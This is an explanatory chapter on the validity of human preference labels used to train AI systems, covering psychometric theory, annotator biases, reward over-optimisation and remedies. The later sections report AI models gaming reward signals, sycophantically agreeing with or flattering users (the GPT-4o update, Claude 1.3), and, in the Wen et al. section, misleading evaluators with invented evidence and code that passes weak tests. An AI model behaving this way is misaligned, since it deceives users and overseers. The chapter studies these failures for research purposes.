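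The way scores for different qualities are combined should also match the construct. Suppose response A gets 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, while response B gets 5 and 8. B has the higher total, 13 to 12, but its lower accuracy might be unacceptable in advice about medication. Messick raises this problem for a test that places students in algebra or calculus, since a student can get a high total while lacking a skill that calculus requires. The alternative is to set a minimum score for each essential skill. A reward model trained on overall preferences can learn to score warmth highly enough to offset errors, and a developer who finds that unacceptable needs a separate measure of accuracy.

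### Associations with other variables

Labels should also relate to other measures as the construct predicts. If a "more helpful" label measures helpfulness, users who receive the preferred response should more often get their code to run or finish the task without asking again. Psychometricians call such an outcome a criterion.

A good criterion can be hard to find. Jenkins, who helped the US Navy develop tests for selecting combat pilots during the Second World War, warned in 1946 that investigators may settle for a convenient measure that covers only a minor part of performance. Flying skill was easy to score, but judgement and emotional adjustment were at least as important and much harder to measure. For AI developers, the convenient measures are thumbs-up clicks and conversation length.

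Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook on measuring AI systems, raises a similar doubt about Chatbot Arena, which collects people's choices between models' responses. Correlation with Arena rankings supports a benchmark's validity only if those choices are themselves a valid measure of quality. Checking preference labels against Arena rankings has an additional problem. Arena votes are also preference labels, so any bias that the labelers and Arena voters share would raise the correlation.

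Expert ratings are more independent, but a single favourable correlation with them can be misleading. In Gooding and Mansoor's study, one reward model correlated much more weakly with experts' ratings of factual consistency than with their ratings of relevance, which a developer who checked only relevance would have missed.

Comparing groups of labelers can also provide evidence of validity. If labels on code measure whether the code works, experienced programmers should prefer the working version more often than people who cannot program. If both groups make similar choices, the labels probably depend on something that non-programmers can see, such as the explanation around the code.

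### A multitrait-multimethod table

Evidence for validity is convergent when measures of the same construct correlate strongly, and discriminant when measures of different constructs correlate more weakly. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and examining both kinds of evidence in one table.

Suppose that one group of annotators rates the helpfulness and honesty of every response, and another group chooses the more helpful and the more honest response in each pair. Every pair then has four scores: the difference in average rating for each quality, and the share of annotators who chose the first response for each quality. The invented table below gives the correlations across pairs, with reliabilities in brackets:

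| | Helpfulness, rating | Honesty, rating | Helpfulness, choice | Honesty, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, rating | (0.80) | | | |
| Honesty, rating | 0.44 | (0.80) | | |
| Helpfulness, choice | 0.60 | 0.24 | (0.80) | |
| Honesty, choice | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 | (0.80) |

The pattern is favourable because measurements of the same quality by different methods correlate at 0.60, higher than the 0.44 for different qualities measured by the same method. Different qualities measured by different methods correlate at only 0.24, so sharing a method adds 0.20 to the correlation between different qualities.

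These numbers would arise if the intended quality accounted for 60% of the variance in each score, the method for 20% and random error for 20%, and if helpfulness and honesty correlated at 0.40. If the quality accounted for only 30% and the method for 50%, reliability would still be 0.80, but the correlation for the same quality across methods would fall to 0.30, and the correlation between different qualities within a method would rise to 0.62. In that case, each group of annotators would mostly be recording a general impression.

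Even the favourable table has another explanation. Suppose that the intended quality accounts for 40% of the variance, a liking for long responses that both groups share accounts for 20%, and the method and random error still account for 20% each. If helpfulness and honesty correlate at only 0.10, every number in the table stays the same. For example, the correlation for the same quality across methods is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that different causal structures can produce identical correlations.

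Ratings and choices are a weak pair of methods for convergent evidence because both depend on people's impressions of the same text. Checking factual claims against sources would be a better second measure of honesty, and observing whether users complete their tasks would be a better one for helpfulness. Agreement between ratings and choices is an easier test, yet the two often disagreed in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, so the convergent evidence is weak. They asked only about overall quality, so their study provides no discriminant evidence.

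### Consequences

Developers collect helpfulness labels because they expect training on them to produce a more helpful model. They can test this by giving users models trained with and without the labels and comparing how well the users do with each. Asking annotators similar to those who provided the labels which model they prefer is a weaker test. It can show that training made annotators like the model more, but if the original annotators misjudged helpfulness, similar annotators are likely to misjudge it too.

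Harmful consequences count against validity only if they come from a fault in the measure. Bandalos considers a test for firefighters that requires applicants to carry heavy weights. Fewer women may pass, but the job requires carrying heavy weights, so this result alone does not make the test invalid. If the job also involved dealing with the public, women were better at this, and the test did not measure it, part of the difference in hiring would come from construct underrepresentation.

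The same reasoning applies to a model that becomes better at helping people write fraudulent emails. The labels it was trained on may measure helpfulness well, and the mistake was then to train for helpfulness alone. If a model instead becomes confidently wrong because annotators couldn't check its claims, the problem is in the labels.

### Rival accounts and constructed preferences

Theorists disagree about what validity is, and their disagreement matters when annotators construct preferences during the task. In the earlier example, an annotator sees a chatbot decline to take sides on a political question, and thinks of its balance one day and its unhelpfulness the next.

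Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. A network for helpfulness might predict that raters are less likely to prefer a response after an error is added to it, and that users who receive the preferred response ask fewer follow-up questions. If a prediction fails, either the measure or the theory is wrong. Preferences that raters form only when asked can fit into such a network, but its predictions would have to account for the wording of the question and anything else that brings balance or unhelpfulness to mind. The label would then measure a rater's reaction to a response in a particular setting.

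Messick's account of validity includes values and social consequences. If one set of instructions makes annotators think of balance and another makes them think of usefulness, the choice of instructions partly determines how the trained model behaves. A developer should therefore state and defend that choice. Critics such as Mehrens (1997) object that including consequences in validity confuses the accuracy of a measurement with the results of using it. The distinction is useful, since a label can be accurate and still be a bad training target. But a developer has to examine both the accuracy of the labels and the results of using them, whether or not the second is called validity.

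Michael Kane proposes stating in detail how scores will be interpreted and used, then testing the assumptions behind that interpretation and use. Kane's 1992 example, a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus, involved seven assumptions. For the political question, the doubtful assumption is that today's choice represents what the annotator would choose on other days. Kane also holds that modest claims need less support. For example, a developer could claim only that 60% of annotators chose the neutral response under particular instructions, but that claim alone would not justify training a model to be neutral.

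Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Evidence helps people find out whether this is true, but it is not what validity consists of. Under this definition, constructed preferences have different implications for different attributes:

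- If the attribute is the annotator's settled opinion about neutrality, and the annotator has none, the label cannot be a valid measure of it.
- If the attribute is the accuracy of the response, the label can still be valid, because accuracy exists before anyone reads the response and can affect the judgement that the annotator constructs.
- If the attribute is helpfulness, the answer depends on the definition. Whether a response solves the user's problem does not depend on the annotator, but whether annotators like it does.

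The definition shows why a high correlation is not enough to establish validity. But a label that depends slightly on accuracy and heavily on length would meet its two conditions if they were read literally, so a developer still has to measure contamination. The definition also requires a theory of how the attribute produces the response, which Bandalos considers daunting in psychology. Stanford AIMS Lab combines the two approaches, using the causal condition to define validity and accumulated evidence to establish it. This combination suits preference labels well because developers can test the causal condition by editing responses.

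### Three roles for annotators

The evidence a developer needs also depends on why the annotators' judgements should count. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about something the designers don't know, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The evidence can concern facts or a population's views, and Coyne recommends different methods for each:

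| Role | Whom to recruit | Suitable question | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Agreement with the designers and with each other |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement with each other |
| Evidence about a population's views | A representative sample, or people who know the population's views | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither form of agreement |
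| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither form of agreement |

InstructGPT is a clear example of extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with those preferences. Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 work as evidence, because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. That classification is less certain, because Anthropic also said it aimed to evaluate training techniques, not to define the terms, so it is unclear what the labels were meant to be evidence of.

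Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that models each annotator and lets a practitioner decide which groups' judgements should count, and in what proportions. This makes the choice of judges explicit. But a practitioner who selects the jury can also influence the verdict, which is hard to reconcile with Coyne's requirement that authority be independent of the designers.

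A project runs into problems when it gives annotators incompatible roles. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the designers cannot then present the rest as representatives of the public. A project can also mix roles unintentionally if its instructions are unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that they could have judged this by the company's standards, their own or the community's.

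Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities: extension for tone, evidence for medication doses and offensiveness, and authority for whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election. Coyne leaves open how much each quality should count when they conflict, so a developer would still have to decide that.

The annotator's role also affects whether constructed preferences are a problem. A juror is supposed to form a view during the trial, and an annotator who exercises authority can reasonably form one while annotating. In a survey of existing opinion, a view that the survey created is an error.

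### Agreement when the target is a population's preferences

Coyne argues that agreement statistics are "clearly out of place" when annotators represent a population's preferences or exercise authority, because there is no reason to expect them to agree. The argument is right about agreement as a standard to meet. If 60% of a population prefers one response and 40% the other, two consistent people chosen at random agree only 52% of the time. Removing annotators to raise that figure would distort the result.

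For a single two-way question, agreement between people also adds nothing to the percentage who chose each response, because that percentage determines it. But guessing can make the percentage wrong. Suppose that 80% of a population prefers response A, and that everyone answers a third of the time by guessing. The survey will find

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.50 = 0.70$$

and a larger sample will not correct it. A retest can reveal the problem, because people will repeat their own answers only 72% of the time. Under these assumptions, a developer can work back from the 72% and the 70% to the true figure of 80%. The correction would be wrong if people were torn between the responses instead of guessing, so the developer also needs to know why their answers change.

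When the target is a population's views, Coyne recommends recording the percentage of annotators who choose each response instead of the majority's choice. That percentage is subject to sampling error. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is about 20 percentage points with five annotators and 1.4 points with 1,000. With three annotators per pair, the only possible percentages are 0, 33, 67 and 100. A reward model can pool information across similar pairs, but the percentage for any one pair is very imprecise.

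Agreement statistics can help a developer decide how many annotators to recruit. Across many pairs, kappa indicates how much the population's preferences differ from pair to pair, relative to the variation between individual labels. If kappa is 0.20, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.43 for percentages based on three annotators and 0.83 for those based on 20. A low kappa here is therefore a reason to recruit more annotators rather than remove those who disagree.

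A panel with the authority to decide must still be an adequate sample of the public. If 60% of the public favours a policy, a random panel of five will vote against it 32% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. A fair procedure might give the small panel's decision some legitimacy, but another panel of the same size could easily have decided the opposite.

Agreement can also help detect unclear questions, as Coyne's own argument about InstructGPT's instructions implies. If rewording a question raises agreement from 55% to 65%, some of the original disagreement may have come from people reading it differently. The new wording may also have pushed annotators towards the designers' view. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could ask annotators to explain the question in their own words.

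## Errors that annotators share and what training does with them

Collecting more labels averages out annotators' random mistakes but not the mistakes they share. A reward model learns the shared mistakes, and reinforcement learning then favours responses that benefit from them. One source of shared mistakes that psychologists have long studied is response biases, which are habits of answering unrelated to what the question measures.

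### Response biases in questionnaires and in labelling

Furr's textbook gives response biases a chapter of their own, and Newsom (2025), in *Response Biases*, a set of university course slides, covers similar ground. Four of them have some counterpart in labelling:

| Response bias | In a questionnaire | In labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Agreeing with a statement whatever it says | Answering yes to "Is this response harmful?"; a choice between two responses offers no yes |
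| Extreme responding | Using mostly the ends of the scale | Distorts ratings and strength of preference, but not which response wins |
| Social desirability | Giving the answer that looks good to others | Choosing the more cautious or polite response because the employer may check |
| Careless responding | Answering without reading properly | Choosing by what shows at a glance, such as length |

Malingering, or pretending to be worse off than one is, matters in criminal and insurance cases but has no obvious counterpart here.

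Careless responding is the error that differs most between questionnaires and labels. Newsom describes it as inconsistent answering that lowers reliability, so high reliability suggests that it is rare. In labeling, carelessness can also raise agreement if many annotators skim and rely on the same cues, because someone who skims two responses can still see which one is longer, has bullet points or is worded more confidently.

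Some of these biases have simple remedies. Test developers counter acquiescence by reversing the wording of half the questions, and AI developers could do the same by asking "Is this harmful?" about some responses and "Is this harmless?" about others. Forced choices remove most of the effect of extreme responding. Randomising the order of responses counters primacy and recency effects (favouring whatever comes first or last). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists these effects among the human biases likely to affect annotators, along with egocentric bias, which may lead annotators to favour responses that match their own beliefs, and myopia, or giving too little weight to later consequences. Lambert adds prefix bias, in which the opening of a response influences the choice too much.

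These lists provide hypotheses about labels more than evidence. Even for questionnaires, Newsom finds few good studies of how often response biases occur and conflicting evidence about how much harm they do.

### How a shared bias raises agreement

Return to the running example, in which the quality of responses has a variance of 4 and annotators' independent errors have a variance of 6. Now suppose that all annotators also like long responses, that this adds a variance of 5 to their ratings, and that length is unrelated to quality:

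| Correlation | Without the shared bias | With the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Between two annotators | 4/10 = 0.40 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Between one annotator's ratings and quality | √(4/10) = 0.63 | √(4/15) = 0.52 |
| Between the average of very many annotators and quality | 1.00 | √(4/9) = 0.67 |

The shared length bias raises agreement among annotators but makes their labels a less accurate measure of quality. Selecting annotators for agreement could add to the problem, because an annotator who ignores length will agree with the others less often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a related point about working conditions. If a whole workforce labels under the same strain, any resulting bias may affect everyone in the same direction, and quality checks based on agreement will not remove it.

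### Confident responses hide their errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many factual errors people notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative, persuasive tone or in a cautious, uncertain one. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. These are the shares of responses in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals:

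| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. Judging by their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 responses per tone, so the assertive responses may not really have contained more errors than the cautious ones. The sample is still large enough to show that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive responses, if the researchers' checks were sound. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements are not strictly unbiased.

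In another experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs and a different group rated their overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers also included some responses to different prompts. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but, apparently because of a halo effect, they also marked them as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

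### A slight preference for length becomes a strong one

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the effect of length from the labels to the trained model. One of their datasets, WebGPT, contains human preferences between long answers to general questions. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. This imbalance is slight, and some of it may be justified, since longer answers can contain more information. But when a reward model was trained on these preferences, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length across responses to the same prompt.

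Training against this reward model lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the total gain in reward remained. The rest came from the shift towards longer responses.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A panel of simulated annotators preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The simulated annotators may have favoured length, but this does not explain the whole result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced longer responses than training on the length formula did (an average of 141 tokens, compared with 118), but had a win rate of only 48%. Singhal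 and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the model could lengthen its responses only by making them more descriptive.

The reward model's training shows how a small imbalance in favor of longer responses can grow. For most pairs, the model's predictions stayed close to even throughout training. It became confident mostly on pairs where the longer response had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually chosen the longer response. Length is easier to learn from text than accuracy. The finished model agreed with 61.5% of held-out labels, not much more than the 55.7% it would have matched by always choosing the longer response.

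### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether annotators had encouraged sycophancy. It used GPT-4 to describe how the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features held constant, a single feature changed the probability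 that annotators preferred a response by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful responses, so the labels reward conflicting qualities when the truth contradicts the user's beliefs.

The design has two weaknesses. GPT-4 assigned the features, and agreement with the user may be a proxy for a feature that was not among the 23. Training had mixed effects. As the researchers selected more strongly for responses that Claude 2's reward model scored highly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

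Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question at Meta with a distinction that the earlier work lacked. Agreeing with a user is only a fault if the user is wrong. They had a language model grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid, and checked the grader against people, who agreed with it on about 92% of 398 examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable:

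| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that annotators reward flattery. But in the last row, people on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured responses that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims, while annotators for Community Alignment, a five-country dataset designed to study diverse values, slightly disfavoured such responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that even when annotators prefer agreement for good reasons, their labels can teach a reward model that agreement is good in general.

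Arena voters judge responses to their own prompts, which might explain some of the difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that labels are more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, because an annotator who shares the user's misconception will prefer the response that repeats it. Comparing the datasets can't test this, since they also differ in their instructions, models and topics. Lambert notes that separating the two roles makes long conversations hard to label, because someone has to choose a response before the conversation can continue.

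### Is the bias in the labels or in the reward model?

A reward model can favour a feature that annotators do not like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to add one feature at a time (extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on a widely used preference dataset.

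On average across the five features, people mildly disliked having more of a feature in isolation (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but it raised the reward models' scores (a correlation of +0.36). The training data may explain why, because when only one of two responses contained a list, that response had the preferred label 65.5% of the time. In ordinary data, a response with a list may also be better organised or more complete, and a reward model that cannot easily detect those qualities can use the list as a substitute.

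Flattery was an exception. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models favoured it at a similar rate, but their choices in individual cases often differed.

If the annotators are biased, the developer needs different annotators, better instructions or some way to check the facts. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the same annotators may be able to correct it by labelling pairs of responses in which the shortcut fails.

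### Why selecting for a score makes it less valid

Suppose that a reward model's score $S$ is the sum of a response's quality $Q$ and a bias $B$, such as a bonus for flattery. Both follow independent normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score has a variance of 2, so its correlation with quality is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Q+B,\,Q)}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.71$$

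This would be a respectable result in a validity study. But training moves the model towards responses with high scores, rather than sampling at random from the whole range. Because quality and bias contribute equally to the score, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality and an expected bias of 1.5 each. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of about 36 responses will get a score of 3 on average.

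Among the 1.7% of responses that score above 3, the correlation between score and quality is only 0.31. The reward model is the same, but here it has to distinguish between responses that all scored well, partly because of bias. The 0.71 is therefore a poor guide to how well the reward model will work late in training.

In this example, quality at least continues to rise with the score. It may not if the bias has a heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. The last column below keeps the variance of the bias at 1 but gives it a heavy-tailed shape (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom):

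| Score of the selected response | Expected quality, normal bias | Expected quality, heavy-tailed bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

At a score of 3, the two cases are almost indistinguishable. Above that, a high score is much more likely to come from extreme bias than from extreme quality, and further selection makes the responses worse. Heavy-tailed bias seems plausible for some features, because a model can always add more praise, confidence or length, even when a response is already correct and complete and cannot become much more correct.

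Coaching can damage a school test in the same way. Pupils who write well-structured history essays without coaching may also understand history better, so structure is a fair sign of understanding. If a teacher then drills everyone in an essay template, structure and marks improve, but understanding may not. Coaching can also raise marks by teaching more history, and likewise some of the gain from RLHF is real improvement. But RLHF is more exposed to this problem than a school test. Pupils sit an exam once or twice, and examiners write new questions every year. During reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each of many thousands of responses, often from a reward model that does not change.

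### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring this decline with people would require new labels at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed "gold" reward model as the annotator. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

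For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $d$ represents how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score is 1.5 at a divergence of 5, peaks at 1.8 near 20, falls to 1.1 at 80 and returns to zero near 150. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 20.

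The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the gold score. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, the usual way to limit over-optimisation, did not measurably raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. The penalty may therefore offer little benefit over stopping earlier.

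The design also excludes errors that annotators share. The gold model's preferences count as correct by definition, so the curves measure only the proxy's failure to reproduce them. If people had supplied the labels and all of them liked flattery, their approval could keep rising while the quality of the responses fell.

Later work found a similar curve without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the results of direct preference optimisation and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that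 Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the number of preference labels but did not derive a law for its effect, and that later studies have often taken the reward model as given, without asking how much optimisation its training data can support.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when the bias is in the annotators' preferences. The ideal solution to the standard RLHF objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

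Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. If every response that agrees has a reward 0.5 higher than every response that corrects the user, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5/\tau}$:

| Original chance of agreeing | After training, $\tau = 0.5$ | After training, $\tau = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

Training amplifies the same bias more when the penalty is weaker. The effect in percentage points is small on prompts where the starting model almost always corrects the user, and largest where it does so only some of the time.

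The gap in average reward between responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user can be misleading, because rewards vary from one response to another. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which correcting responses have the higher average reward, but a few agreeing ones have extremely high rewards. In this case, weak optimisation reduces agreement but strong optimisation increases it.

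To see how common such gaps are, the researchers added a mistaken suggestion or challenge from the user to factual questions, then generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score for about 30–40% of prompts. Selecting the best-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, so the same training can also make a model more willing to correct people. This is only a partial check on the theory, because selecting by a reward model's scores should favour whatever that model scores highly, although the researchers measured the gaps on responses from a different language model.

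### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

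Before release, the update's results looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive reactions and later called that decision wrong.

The clicks and the A/B test both recorded largely whether people liked the responses at the time, so their agreement was poor evidence that the responses were good for users. The expert testers used a different method and noticed a problem. OpenAI's account does not compare versions trained with and without the clicks, so it does not show how much the clicks contributed to the problem.

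OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### Work that annotators cannot check

Annotators are especially likely to share an error when none of them can verify the response. They then have to judge it by how convincing it looks, and training rewards whatever makes it look convincing.

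Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long texts and with programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each response was correct, and the researchers compared their decisions with known answers. After RLHF, people approved of more responses, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong responses that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for programming. If half of all responses are wrong, a 24-point increase would raise overall approval by 12 points even if the number of correct responses stayed the same.

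The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, but evaluators approved of these responses, so training made them more common. More time or better tools might have helped the evaluators, so the size of the effect probably depends on both. The experiment used known answers only to check the results. Without that check, a developer relying on the evaluators' approval would have concluded that both models had improved.

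### Feedback after the outcome is known

Some responses that are hard to check at first become easy to check later. If a shopping assistant wrongly says that a television has a certain feature, the customer may be happy with the advice until the television arrives. A label collected straight after the conversation depends on the customer's prediction of how things will turn out, which the assistant's response has influenced.

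*RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) proposes asking evaluators to judge advice in hindsight. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so the method first shows evaluators a simulation of what would plausibly happen after the advice. In tests on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, training on immediate feedback could increase satisfaction while making the advice less useful. Training on hindsight feedback produced more useful advice. However, these were narrow tasks with clear outcomes, and a simulation can show evaluators only the consequences it includes.

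Hindsight also adds errors, because good advice can turn out badly. Suppose the better of two pieces of advice succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 40%. If each is tried once, exactly one succeeds in 54% of cases, and it is the better one in 78% of those. In the other 22%, the label is wrong because of luck, an error that more labels would average out. People also tend to judge the same decision more harshly when they know it ended badly, as Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated in 1988, so evaluators may blame advice for bad luck.

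For some requests, the outcome comes too late to be useful. A user can run a program within minutes, but career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things will have affected the result.

### What the remedies achieve

Researchers have measured how well several methods reduce these biases. The first four rows come from Singhal and colleagues and the last from Bharadwaj and colleagues. In the Stack Exchange data, users' upvotes on technical answers replace annotators' labels.

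| Remedy | Improvement | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the data so that longer responses win and lose equally often (WebGPT) | Correlation of reward with length falls from 0.72 to −0.13 | Accuracy on held-out labels falls from 61.5% to 52.6% |
| The same balancing (Stack Exchange) | Correlation falls from 0.55 to −0.09 | Accuracy falls from 70% to 61.9% |
| Add pairs in which a response to another prompt loses (WebGPT) | Correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.35 | Accuracy is 62.5% |
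| Triple the penalty for moving away from the starting model (WebGPT) | Average length falls from 230 to 120 tokens | Wins 45% of comparisons with standard training |
| Add pairs in which the rejected response has a planted fault | Disagreement with people falls from 39.4% to 32.5% | Disagreement rises for lists and flattery |

The lower accuracy after balancing is hard to interpret. If the held-out labels also favour longer responses, a reward model that ignores length will match fewer of them even if it judges quality better. On Stack Exchange, the language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter responses than the one trained with the standard reward model (148 tokens against 257), and simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time. On WebGPT, an accuracy of 52.6% is close to guessing, so removing the length signal seems to have left the reward model with little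 other signal to learn from. A developer can't tell these cases apart by testing on more labels of the same kind.

Adding pairs with planted faults helped most with vagueness, where the reward model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points, and with jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The feature is always a fault in the added pairs, so they overcorrect when the reward model already favored the feature no more than people did.

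Changing the annotators' task is cheaper than changing the data. Hosking and colleagues found that when people looked for specific errors before rating overall quality, their ratings more closely reflected nearly every type of error. But this only helps ratings reflect the errors that people notice, and crowdworkers missed most factual errors in assertive responses even when looking for them.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would return agreement to its original level and change the rest of the training as little as possible. They prove that this is the smallest sufficient correction but do not test the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected the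 best of several responses. The method requires a reliable way to recognise agreement and false beliefs during training, because a penalty on all agreement would also lower the reward for the many responses that agree with users who are right.

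## When groups of annotators understand the question differently

A mistake that only some annotators make, unlike one they all share, produces disagreement, which a developer may take for a difference in values. The wording of the question can cause such disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable.

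Take the blunt and the warm response to the user who is panicking about a presentation. If half the annotators read "helpful" as informative and half read it as supportive, the labels split evenly. They would also split evenly if everyone read "helpful" as "best for this user", but half cared more about preparing the user and half about calming them down. People who read the word differently are answering different questions, while people with different priorities are giving different answers to the same question. More specific questions can separate the two cases:

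| Question | Annotators read "helpful" differently | Annotators have different priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is more informative? | Nearly all choose the blunt one | Nearly all choose the blunt one |
| Which response is more supportive? | Nearly all choose the warm one | Nearly all choose the warm one |
| Which response is more helpful? | Even split | Even split |
| Which response should the assistant send this user? | Most agree | Even split |

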